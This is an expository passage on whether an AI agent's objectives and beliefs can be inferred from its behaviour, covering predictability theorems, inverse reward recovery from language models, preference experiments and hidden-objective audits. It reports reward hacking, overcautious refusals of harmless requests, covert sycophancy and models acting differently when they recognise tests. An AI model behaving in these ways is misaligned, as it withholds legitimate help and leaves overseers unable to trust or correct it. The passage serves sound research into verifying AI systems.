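Bellot and colleagues call an agent *weakly predictable* in a new situation if the observer can rule out at least one decision, and *strongly predictable* if the observer can rule out all but one. Their first theorem gives the exact condition for weak predictability when someone fixes a variable. In the medical example, it reduces to

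known lead of the better treatment > share of patients whose blood pressure changes.

If this condition fails, there are always two world models that fit the data but lead to opposite preferences, so no analysis of the same data can determine which preference is correct.

The condition is hard to meet because the known lead can't exceed the share of patients already at level 1. That share is 0.4 here, which is less than 0.6, so the observer could not have ruled out either treatment even if it had failed for every recorded patient at that level. The observer can use the records to rule out a treatment only if more than half of the recorded patients are already at level 1.

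### What tightens or loosens the bounds

Observing the agent in several environments helps, provided the agent is grounded in each. Suppose the new situation fixes both blood pressure and diet, and that 70 per cent of recorded patients already have the fixed blood pressure and, independently, 70 per cent already have the fixed diet. Only 49 per cent match on both, so the known lead would have to exceed 0.51, which is impossible. If the AI has also worked in a clinic that fixes everyone's diet, 70 per cent of the patients there match the new situation, and the lead has to exceed only 0.30.

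Knowledge of causes can also narrow the bounds, which are wide because a hidden factor might influence both blood pressure and recovery. Without such a factor, patients already at level 1 would be representative of everyone else. Treatment 1 works for all of these patients and treatment 0 for half, so the gap would be exactly 0.5. Bellot and colleagues show that a weaker assumption, that a recorded variable accounts for the hidden influence, also tightens the bounds. But the AI has to accept the assumption too, because the prediction depends on its beliefs.

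Other changes make prediction harder. The table gives the lower bounds calculated for the gap between the two treatments in the medical example. The observer can rule out a treatment only if the gap in favour of the other has a lower bound above 0.

| What the observer can assume | Gap in favour of treatment 1 | Gap in favour of treatment 0 |
|---|---|---|
| correct beliefs, blood pressure fixed at level 1 | −0.40 | −0.80 |
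| beliefs that may be wrong by up to 0.1 | −0.55 | −0.88 |
| a proxy objective that usually agrees about good outcomes | −0.64 | −0.82 |
| a new population with 90 per cent at level 1 | −0.55 | −1 |
| an unspecified change | −1 | −1 |

The figures for slightly wrong beliefs come from random sampling. If the AI's probability for any event can be wrong by 0.1 under each treatment, the exact worst cases are −0.6 and −0.9.

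With a proxy objective, the observer no longer knows the AI's exact objective. Here, the AI's own measure is assumed to count a good recorded outcome as good at least 90 per cent of the time. Patients at level 1 for whom treatment 1 works make up 0.4 of all recorded patients, so the bound in favour of treatment 1 is 0.9 × 0.4 − 1 = −0.64. Perfect agreement about good outcomes would improve this only to −0.6, because the AI might still count some bad outcomes as good. An observer who knows nothing about how the two measures are related gets a bound of −1.

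The new population consists of older patients. The observer and the AI both know that 90 per cent of them have blood pressure at level 1, compared with 40 per cent before, but neither knows why. The bounds apply to the patients at that level and are not tight, so the AI may be more predictable than they suggest.

In the last row, the AI knows that the process behind blood pressure will change but has no information about how. Theorem 3 proves that the observer then can't rule out any decision, whatever the data. A gap of −1 is the lowest possible, so the observer has learned nothing about the new choice from all the recorded behaviour.

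A verifier who wants to judge the agent's intentions faces a similar limit. Suppose the verifier asks how much the agent believes a patient's outcome would have differed if the patient had belonged to another group. Bellot and colleagues prove that the answers consistent with the agent's behaviour in one environment always span a range of width 1 that includes zero, which would mean no difference. That behaviour therefore can't establish either that the agent believes its decision is unfair or that it believes the decision is close to fair.

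These theorems assume world models without feedback loops, so they don't cover common situations such as a treatment that changes blood pressure, which then changes the next treatment. Their bounds also leave out the extra uncertainty from a limited number of records.

### Inferring beliefs from behaviour

A verifier can try to infer the agent's beliefs as well as its objective. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers the goal from the policy and the environment. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) shows how to infer a model of the environment from the policy and the goals.

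One method gives the agent a choice between two incompatible goals. Suppose a lever sometimes opens a door. The investigator asks the agent to pull it 50 times and to aim either for at most k openings or for more than k. A competent agent chooses whichever is more likely. If it aims for "more than k" when k is 34 but for "at most k" when k is 35, it acts as if the lever works about 70 per cent of the time.

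The error in a recovered probability P is at most

√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))),

where n is the number of subgoals the agent can pursue in sequence, and δ is the largest proportion by which its chance of success falls short of the best possible. For P = 0.5, n = 51 and a perfect agent, the error is at most 0.1. If the agent succeeds only half as often as it could, the limit rises to about 0.14. In a simulated environment with 20 states, the recovered models became more accurate as the agents learned to pursue longer goals, even though the agents failed completely at some goals.

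The algorithm behind this theorem recovers a model of the true environment, but a verifier needs the agent's beliefs, including the mistaken ones. Richens and colleagues show that the same algorithm recovers those beliefs if the agent acts almost optimally by its own world model. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the theorem to agents that see only part of their environment, and its version requires far fewer goals.

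The method works only if the investigator can give the agent many different goals, so it can't be used on an agent with one fixed objective. It also reveals nothing about the probabilities if the agent considers only the immediate result of its actions. *World Models in Pieces* (2026) adds that a model recovered from an agent that is not competent at the goals it is given can explain the agent's policy and still be wrong about the environment.

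An investigator who knows an agent's single objective can vary the agent's environment and observe its choices. *Math for AI safety* (2026) illustrates this with an agent that chooses between two treatments. If the agent keeps choosing optimally as the causes around it change, the investigator can infer from its choices the causal structure and probabilities of everything that affects its utility. But this requires watching the agent adapt to many changes, and how it adapts is much of what the investigator wanted to predict.

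### Beliefs and decisions in language models

Asking a language model what it believes helps predict its behaviour only if the model acts on the belief it states. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (Yamin, Tang et al., 2026) tested whether models do so on four medical diagnosis tasks. The study asked each model for the probability that a patient had a condition and, in a separate conversation, whether it would diagnose the condition, rule it out or defer.

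The main test needs no assumption about the model's objective. It compares patients to whom the model gives the same probability of illness, such as 30 per cent. If that probability reflects all the information available to the model, the patients it diagnoses should be ill no more often than those it doesn't. If they are ill more often, the decision used information that the stated probability left out.

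All 16 combinations of model and task failed this test, though often by a small margin. Adding the model's decision to its stated probability reduced the error in predicting the true diagnosis by about 5 or 6 per cent on average for DeepSeek R1 and two versions of GPT-5, and by 15 per cent for Llama 4 Scout. Yamin and colleagues note that a sophisticated agent could pass the test while deliberately misreporting its beliefs.

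In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) inferred beliefs from several answers instead of one. They gave nine models 500 cases in each of three areas: screening for kidney disease, finding the werewolf in a game of hidden roles, and forecasting the results of social science experiments. For each case they asked 16 questions, some about probabilities and some about decisions. They summarised a model's belief about each case as a single number, which they inferred from some of the answers and used to predict the others.

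For the most capable models, the inferred belief ordered pairs of cases correctly 80 to 95 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing, and explained 60 to 90 per cent of the variation in the answers. Weaker models were much less predictable. For the best models, a single stated probability had more than 90 per cent of the predictive power of the belief inferred from all the other answers.

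One of their tests comes close to the fifth premise, because the prompt states the objective. A model might be told to act if the probability is above one third, told to treat a missed case as twice as bad as a false alarm, or offered a bet that pays two to one. All three imply the same threshold for a model that maximises its expected score. When the researchers fitted their predictor to two of these framings and applied it to the third, it explained roughly 60 to 80 per cent of the variation for the strongest models. Weaker models often needed a higher probability to act when the question was about a bet, so the stated objective predicted their decisions less well.

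Beliefs also varied between runs of the same model. When Smolin and Wilder had two of the models reason about a case several times, the reasoning text accounted for about half of the variation in the probabilities the models then gave. A verifier who measures a belief in one run may therefore mispredict the model's behaviour in the next. The predictions also concerned single yes-or-no decisions about cases that the model had already answered questions on. In the medical example, the observer has no answers about patients on the second drug, and a verifier could ask for them only after thinking of that drug.

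Results were less encouraging for an agent that had to take many steps. Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, studied GPT-OSS-20B in a grid with a key and a locked door. They used inverse reinforcement learning to infer how much the model valued each state, and probes to decode its representation of its own position. Random guessing among the four moves would be right 25 per cent of the time. The inferred values predicted 29.2 per cent of the model's moves in new states when it had to answer without reasoning, and 45.2 per cent when it reasoned first.

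The researchers also measured how much value the model's moves lost, according to its inferred values, compared with the best move given its decoded beliefs. Reasoning reduced this loss from 0.467 to 0.268, so the model's moves became more consistent with those beliefs. But the decoded beliefs became less precise, and the probe identified the exact square in only 13.1 per cent of new states, down from 34.8 per cent.

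In three cases the model correctly reported that a wall blocked its way and then chose to walk into it. The model's preferred move changed 682 times, and only 14 of those changes came with a change in the accuracy of any of its reports about the grid. But inserting a sentence that favoured its second-choice move usually made the model switch to that move.

The predictions may be poor partly because Okcu and colleagues fitted a simple value model that looks only one step ahead. *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models* (2026) also found that the relationship between beliefs and actions depends on the instructions. The dominant belief inside a model differed with the action it chose, but telling Llama to prioritise the user seemed to let it act on less dominant beliefs.

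### Ruling out unsafe actions

The most defensible version of the argument requires only that a known objective rule out unacceptable actions. Dennett's example is a chess computer that will not take your knight because it knows that doing so would lose its rook. An opponent can rely on this without knowing which move the computer will make instead.

Knowing an agent's objective lets a verifier rule out an unsafe action only if that action is clearly worse by the agent's own objective. If an agent wants only to reach its goal quickly, and breaking a glass partition is the best way to do that, a verifier who knows the objective should predict the damage. The verifier also needs data on the effects of each action, including the unsafe one.

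Suppose these conditions hold for a medical AI with three treatments, and that 90 per cent of recorded patients already have blood pressure at level 1. As a share of all patients, the known successes at that level are 0.55 for treatment 0, 0.60 for treatment 1 and 0.05 for treatment 2. The second drug changes the blood pressure of the remaining 10 per cent, so the observer can rule out a treatment only if another leads it by more than 0.10. Treatment 1 leads treatment 0 by only 0.05, so the observer can't tell which of them the AI will prescribe. But it leads treatment 2 by 0.55, so the AI expects treatment 1 to do better by at least 0.45. The observer can therefore rule out treatment 2 even if the AI sometimes overlooks differences as large as 0.2. If treatment 2 is the only dangerous one, the verifier can approve the AI for these patients without knowing which of the other two it will choose.

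## Objectives inferred from language models

Since 2024, researchers have tried several steps of the argument on language models by inferring an objective from a model's answers, inspecting that objective, and testing what it predicts. Some researchers compare a model's answers before and after training and look for a reward that explains the change. Others have models choose between outcomes or tasks and infer their preferences from the choices, much as economists do with people.

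### A reward from the change in a model's answers

Developers who use RLHF usually train a model to earn a high reward without drifting too far from its starting point. For a single prompt, let π₀(y) be the probability that the model gives answer y before training, and π(y) the probability afterwards. Training tries to maximise

average of R(y) − β × average of log(π(y)/π₀(y)),

with both averages taken over the trained model's answers. The second average measures drift, and β sets how heavily it counts. (This β is the strength of a penalty, unlike the β of Boltzmann choice.)

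At the maximum, moving a little probability from one answer to another gains nothing. Each unit of extra probability on y gains R(y) − β log(π(y)/π₀(y)) − β, so this quantity must be the same for every answer to the prompt. Rearranging gives

R(y) = β log(π(y)/π₀(y)) + a constant for that prompt.

Suppose a user asks for comments on an essay, the model has three possible answers, and β is 0.1. With the constant set to 0, the rewards are:

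| Answer | Probability before | Probability after | Ratio | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| criticism | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.4 | −0.09 |
| mixed comments | 0.3 | 0.3 | 1 | 0 |
| praise | 0.2 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 0.09 |

The formula gives a reward for any two models with the same possible outputs. Suppose an engineer adds random noise to a model's weights until it writes gibberish. If R is β times the log ratio of the damaged model's probabilities to the original's, then perfect training on R would produce exactly the damaged model. Like the reward for exactly the observed actions, this reward always exists, so its existence is no evidence that the trained model has a goal such as praising people. A goal becomes plausible only if something much simpler than the two models, such as a few readable features, reproduces the log ratio, including on new kinds of prompt.

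The log ratio also gives the reward only up to a constant that can differ from one prompt to the next, so an observer can't tell from it which of two prompts a model would rather answer. If the observer doesn't know β, the scale of the reward is unknown too. Behaviour that training didn't change cancels out of the ratio. If the model flattered users in 30 per cent of its answers both before and after training, the reward for flattery is 0, even if a verifier would object to that much flattery.

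Anyone who can read both models' probabilities can calculate the log ratio directly. A separate reward function is still useful, because an outside auditor may have only samples of the answers and because a reward built on features is easier to examine than two language models. Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *IR³*, fit a reward function from samples. For each prompt, they mix one answer from the trained model with four from the original and train a network to give the trained model's answer the highest score. The network does best when its scores equal the log ratio plus a constant. In the essay example, if the network sees one answer from each model, and one is praise and the other criticism, the odds that the praise came from the trained model are 2.5 to 0.4, a probability of 86 per cent.

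### How well the recovered rewards fit

Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues (2024), in *Insights from the Inverse*, made an early attempt to infer objectives from language models, using two small Pythia models with 70 million and 410 million parameters. They trained the models by RLHF to write less toxic text, with a toxicity classifier as the reward. They then fitted a new reward, a single linear layer on top of a frozen language model, to score non-toxic answers from the trained model above toxic answers from the original.

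The recovered reward classified 500 held-out sentences, half of them toxic, with 84 per cent accuracy for the smaller model and 89 per cent for the larger. Both figures were slightly better than the original classifier's, so they measure how well the reward detects toxicity, not how closely it matches the training reward. The researchers had also sorted the answers by toxicity before fitting the reward, which made toxicity the obvious difference for the method to find. An auditor who didn't know the purpose of the training could not have done this.

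The fitting produced a new version of the reward on each of 60 passes through the data. For the smaller model, eight versions performed similarly well, but some mainly punished toxic sentences while others mainly rewarded harmless ones. Joselowitz and colleagues see this variety as a strength, because a developer can choose the version that suits the task. A verifier, however, has to find out which version describes the model, or check them all. Individual scores can also mislead. One reward for the smaller model gave toxic sentences an average of 1.07, which on its own suggests a mild preference for toxicity, but it gave the other sentences an average of 11.06.

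The researchers also trained the original models on the recovered rewards. For the smaller model, the share of toxic continuations fell from 12.4 to 6.2 per cent, compared with 6.7 per cent after training on the true reward. For the larger model, it fell from 23.7 to 22.3 per cent with the recovered reward and to 22.2 per cent with the true reward, so there was little improvement to reproduce.

Several of the same researchers later applied Bayesian IRL to language models. *The Alignment Auditor* (Bou, Patel and colleagues, 2025) defines the reward as a weighted sum of features from the language model's internal activity.

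1. Give every weight a bell-shaped starting distribution centred on 0.
2. For each prompt, pair an answer from the trained model with one from the original, and treat the pair as a Bradley–Terry comparison that the trained model's answer won.
3. Update the distribution in five rounds, starting each round from the result of the one before.
4. Flag answers whose reward is still uncertain.
5. Train the original model on the average reward, and compare it with a model trained on the true reward.

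On toxicity, the recovered reward ranked the trained model's answer above the original's in 75 per cent of pairs for Llama-3.2-1B and 77 per cent for Llama-3.1-8B. On helpfulness, the figures were 72.5 and 72.9 per cent. These accuracies are hard to judge without knowing the highest possible figure, which can be below 100 per cent because two models often give answers so similar that a reward can't be used to distinguish them. In the essay example, even the exact log ratio would identify the trained model's answer only about 70 per cent of the time, counting ties as guesses.

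When trained on the reward recovered in the first round, the model learned to avoid toxic words by writing fragments such as "Edit. And". This is *reward hacking*, in which a model earns a high reward by exploiting a flaw in how the reward is calculated. With the rewards recovered in later rounds, the model wrote fluent answers on the right topic, and toxicity fell about as much as with the true reward.

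This would have been hard to predict from the rewards' accuracy. In a separate comparison, a reward inferred in one round ranked 76.0 per cent of pairs correctly, and one inferred in five rounds ranked 75.2 per cent. As with the robot that learned to spin, a reward can fit the recorded behaviour and still produce bad behaviour once a model optimises it.

Bou and colleagues attribute the improvement to a narrower distribution over rewards. In that comparison, their measure of its volume, the sum of the logarithms of the weights' variances, was −196 after one round and −897 after five. Because this sum covers the weights of 2,048 features in Llama-3.2-1B, the difference, spread evenly, would make each weight's standard deviation only about 16 per cent smaller. In exact Bayesian inference, dividing the same pairs into rounds would not change the final distribution, so the extra narrowing must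 come from additional pairs or from the method's approximations. The distribution also covers only weighted sums of the chosen features, so it can become very narrow around the wrong reward if the right one is not such a sum.

The uncertainty is still useful as a warning. When the researchers inserted irrelevant keywords into prompts, the variance of the reward identified the affected answers with a score of 0.86 to 0.88, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A toxicity classifier scored below 0.6. The variance also correlated at 0.989 with an answer's distance from the training data. This is nearly automatic when the reward is a weighted sum, because each feature adds its squared size times the variance of its weight, so unusual features make the reward uncertain. The variance can therefore flag unfamiliar text, but it does not catch confident mistakes about familiar text.

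Beigi and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B separately on five known reward models. The rank correlation between recovered and true rewards ranged from 0.81 to 0.89, although the paper's introduction gives it as at least 0.89 throughout. The two rewards agreed on 84 to 88 per cent of pairs of answers. Agreement was also high among the best-scoring answers, where reward hacking is most likely, with an overlap of 89 to 93 per cent between the top tenth under each reward.

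After the original model was trained on the recovered rewards, GPT-4 chose its answers over those of the model under investigation in 46 to 49 per cent of comparisons, close to the 50 per cent expected of identical models. In one comparison of methods, the model's average true reward was 2.15 before training, 4.55 after training on the true reward and 4.41 after training on the recovered one.

These retraining results show that the method captured the change, but they are weaker evidence about goals. The formula guarantees that training the original model on the exact log ratio, with the same penalty for drift, will reproduce the trained model. The same is true of the noise-damaged model. Retraining from the same starting point can expose a poor fit, as it did for the first-round reward of Bou and colleagues, but a good result does not show that the model will pursue the same objective elsewhere.

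### Putting a recovered reward into words

A recovered reward is usually a neural network, or a list of weights on features that have no names. To make theirs readable, Beigi and colleagues use a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites another network's internal activity as a combination of many features, only a few of which are active at once. The last layer of their reward network is linear, so the reward becomes a sum:

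R = ω₁f₁ + ω₂f₂ + … + a constant,

where fᵢ is how active feature i is and ωᵢ is how much it adds to the reward. GPT-4o then names a feature by reading the passages that activate it most.

To find the features behind reward hacking, the researchers need about 100 to 500 answers that they already know to be hacked. They compare each feature's contribution to the reward on these answers with its usual contribution. The method flags every feature that raises the reward and contributes more than two standard deviations above its usual amount. For example, it would flag a feature that usually adds 0.3, with a standard deviation of 0.2, but adds 0.9 on the hacked answers, which is three standard deviations higher.

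This method flagged 22 features in a model that had learned to write needlessly long answers. They fell into four groups: elaboration, restatement, unnecessary caveats and padded lists. In an overcautious model it flagged 19, including stock refusals and hedging phrases. Retraining with a penalty on the flagged features reduced refusals of harmless requests from 23.4 to 8.2 per cent, while refusals of harmful requests rose from 89.8 to 91.2 per cent. This is fairly strong evidence that the features matter to the behaviour, because changing their reward changed what the model did.

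The method needs examples, so it is limited to faults that someone has already noticed. Beigi and colleagues acknowledge that it is less suited to unanticipated hacking. An investigator could read the labels of the most heavily weighted features without any examples, but would then have to judge from a label such as "caveats" whether the feature was a fault or a sensible precaution.

Chen, Koyejo and Guestrin (2026), in *Discovering Implicit Large Language Model Alignment Objectives*, look for unexpected objectives and describe them in ordinary sentences. Their method, Obj-Disco, needs copies of the model saved at intervals during training, and the reward that the training used. It builds up a short list of objectives one at a time:

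1. Find prompts for which the current list explains the reward badly.
2. Show a language model how the answers to these prompts changed during training, and ask it to propose objectives that describe the trend.
3. Choose the proposal that most reduces the unexplained part of the reward.
4. Keep it only if several language models, given just the description, score answers much as the objective does, and if the scores follow a regular trend over training.

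Chen and colleagues examined a model trained on a public reward model for helpfulness. In a representative run, Obj-Disco found that training had favoured specific, clear advice (weight 0.35), longer answers (0.27) and greater permissiveness in discussing illegal or unethical acts (0.08). A developer would not have expected the last of these from the reward model's name alone.

Obj-Disco found some kind of misaligned objective in 58.8 per cent of 34 runs, so a verifier who ran it once would have had about a 41 per cent chance of missing the problem. A list of 15 objectives written in advance found one in 44.1 per cent of runs, and asking a language model to propose objectives from a random sample of answers never found one.

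Models trained on the discovered objectives earned more than 90 per cent of the true reward earned by models trained on it directly. This measure can overstate the effect of training because it includes reward the model could already earn beforehand. If a model earns 8 before training and 10 after training on the true reward, one that earns 9 after training on the discovered objectives scores 90 per cent but has made only half the improvement.

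People had more trouble with the results than these figures suggest. When participants saw sample answers that Obj-Disco had chosen to illustrate an objective, they picked the right description from four options 39.9 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for guessing. In another study, participants picked which of four models behaved most like the original trained model, and chose the one trained on Obj-Disco's objectives 35.6 per cent of the time, more often than any other. These results suggest that people may struggle to connect even an easily read description, such as "increase response length", with the behaviour it stands for.

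Obj-Disco explains the reward that developers trained the model on, so it finds the training objective, which the model may not itself represent. It also requires access to that reward. It may be most useful before deployment, when developers want to know what else their reward encourages.

### Predictions for other kinds of task

The recovered rewards describe how a model answers prompts similar to those used to infer the rewards. Verifying a model requires predicting other kinds of behaviour, and experiments on models' preferences come closer to testing such predictions.

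In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (June 2026) asked seven language models to choose between pairs of outcomes, such as saving some number of people from one country or some number from another. They fitted a *utility* to each outcome, a number for how much the model favours it, so that a larger difference between two utilities means a more predictable choice. The utilities predicted held-out choices with 94 per cent accuracy on average, and at least 89 per cent for every combination of model and outcome type.

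They then used the same outcomes as incentives. Each model wrote essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations from Chinese as entries in a competition. The prompt promised that if the entry won, a sponsor would fund an outcome, which had either a high or a low utility for that model. Three language models judged each pair of entries without seeing the promise. The table excludes ties and includes other changes to the prompt the researchers tested.

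| Prompt for the first entry | Prompt for the second entry | How often the first won |
|---|---|---|
| high-utility outcome | low-utility outcome | 51.2% |
| explicit call for effort | no such call | 76.8% |
| "world-class" writer or translator | "skilled" writer or translator | 61.2% |
| harmful outcome | no outcome | 40.5% |

The 51.2 per cent is indistinguishable from chance, and none of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a reliable effect. Larger differences in utility did not produce one, nor did letting the models reason before writing essays. Asking the models for effort showed that they could have written better essays and that the judges would have noticed.

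A verifier who treated the utilities as a general objective would have wrongly predicted that the models would work harder for outcomes they preferred. The result does not prove that the models have no such objective, since a model that wanted an outcome but did not believe the sponsor's promise would have no reason to try harder. Disbelief alone does not easily explain why promises of harmful outcomes made the work worse, though training to avoid harmful topics might produce that effect without any belief about the sponsor. Zhou and Ackerman did not test the newest frontier models, because of the cost.

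A month later, Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, reported a case where a simple objective describes choices well. Twelve models chose between investment portfolios, each with an expected return μ and a standard deviation σ, both in per cent. The researchers assumed that a portfolio's value to the model is

value = μ − c(μ² + σ²),

where a larger c means a stronger aversion to risk. For open models, they read the scores behind the choice directly, and the formula explained between 89 and 98 per cent of the variation. All twelve models were averse to risk, with c ranging from about 0.003 to 0.011.

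The differences can change which portfolio the formula predicts a model will choose. Suppose one portfolio has a return of 5 per cent with a standard deviation of 10, and another has a return of 10 per cent with a standard deviation of 30. For GPT-4o, with an estimated c of 0.007, the formula gives values of about 4.1 and 3.0, so it predicts the safer portfolio. For GPT-4o mini, with a c of 0.004, the values are 4.5 and 6.0, so it predicts the riskier one.

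Every model favoured portfolios with higher return and lower risk, and the models' preferences rarely formed cycles. But when both options were the same portfolio, several models almost always chose the same label. Adding a third portfolio that was worse than both of the others also changed the odds of choosing one of those two over the other. When a model is nearly indifferent between two portfolios, their labels or the presence of a third option can therefore decide its choice, and a verifier who knew only c would not foresee this.

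Buchanan and Foster also installed preferences in Llama 3.1 8B, whose c was originally about 0.009. They fine-tuned it towards targets of 0.0001 and 0.0045, and report that its choices then matched the targets with high precision. This is a useful check because they knew which preference they had installed. But they trained the model to give the right odds on portfolio menus and measured the result on portfolio menus. They caution that a preference measured this way need not describe behaviour outside that class of choices. For example, a model retrained to take more risks on these menus might not take more risks when running a business.

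In these two studies, the models' choices had no consequences for them. By contrast, *AI Revealed Preferences* (Wang, Lobanova and colleagues, August 2026) had 20 models choose between two tasks and then start work on the one they picked. Models chose the shorter version of tedious tasks, such as sorting words, more often than the shorter version of creative tasks, such as inventing metaphors. The difference was larger in more capable models.

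Models also avoided questions to which an honest answer would be unwelcome. The effect was −310 points on the Elo scale used to rank chess players, so a model would choose such a question over an otherwise similar one only about 14 per cent of the time. Wang and colleagues call this covert sycophancy. A verifier who scored only the models' answers would miss it. The cause is less certain, because language models labelled the questions, and the tested models may have been reacting to something else these questions share.

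Wang and colleagues argue that training objectives do not easily explain many of these preferences, since developers train models to do tedious work. They could not compare the models with versions from before this training, so the preferences may come from the earlier stage in which models learn to predict text. If so, comparing answers before and after RLHF would not reveal them, because anything RLHF leaves unchanged cancels in the log ratio.

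Preferences also varied with the kind of task. When the 20 models had free time to write, they behaved alike, and 84 per cent of their essays were contemplative. When they had free time with software tools, their behaviour diverged. Some drew mathematical patterns, and GPT 5.4 read astronomy news. Someone who had inferred from the essays that the models loved contemplation would not have predicted either activity.

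### Known rewards and recognised tests

All four studies that recover a training objective checked their results against a reward the researchers already knew. The studies needed a known reward to score their methods, but these checks leave out the case that matters most to a verifier, in which the model has learned something other than its training reward. As in the mazes with red doors, the intended objective and a different one may lead to the same answers on every training prompt. The recovered reward would then be the same whichever objective the model had learned, so a correlation of 0.89 can't show which one it was.

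A harder test is to plant an objective in a model and hide it from the investigators. In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues had separate teams try to discover such an objective. The teams' evidence included training data and the model's internal features as well as its answers. This is closer to a verifier's position, and it lets investigators use one kind of evidence to follow up a suspicion raised by another. Chen and colleagues point out that such audits still look for a single objective that someone knows, whereas developers often can't anticipate everything training will produce.

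The other limit is that the model giving the answers may recognise that it is being tested, and Wang and colleagues cite evidence that recent models often do. If a model behaves differently in tests, an observer who sees only tests will infer an objective that describes only its behaviour in tests.

Suppose a model refused a dangerous request half the time before training, and now refuses it 99 per cent of the time when it recognises a test and 60 per cent of the time otherwise. The reward for refusing exceeds the reward for complying by β × ln(99/1) ≈ 4.6β in the tests but only β × ln(60/40) ≈ 0.4β in ordinary use. An auditor who relied on these tests would overestimate the preference for refusing in ordinary use by a factor of about eleven, and more tests of the same kind would make the auditor more confident in the wrong estimate.

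Wang and colleagues think their results are less exposed to this problem because the models really had to do the tasks they chose and most choices had no obvious right answer. Neither reason helps with toxic text or dangerous requests, where the right answer is usually obvious. An auditor can instead fit the reward to records of ordinary use, but those records will contain few of the rare and dangerous situations that the tests were designed to cover.
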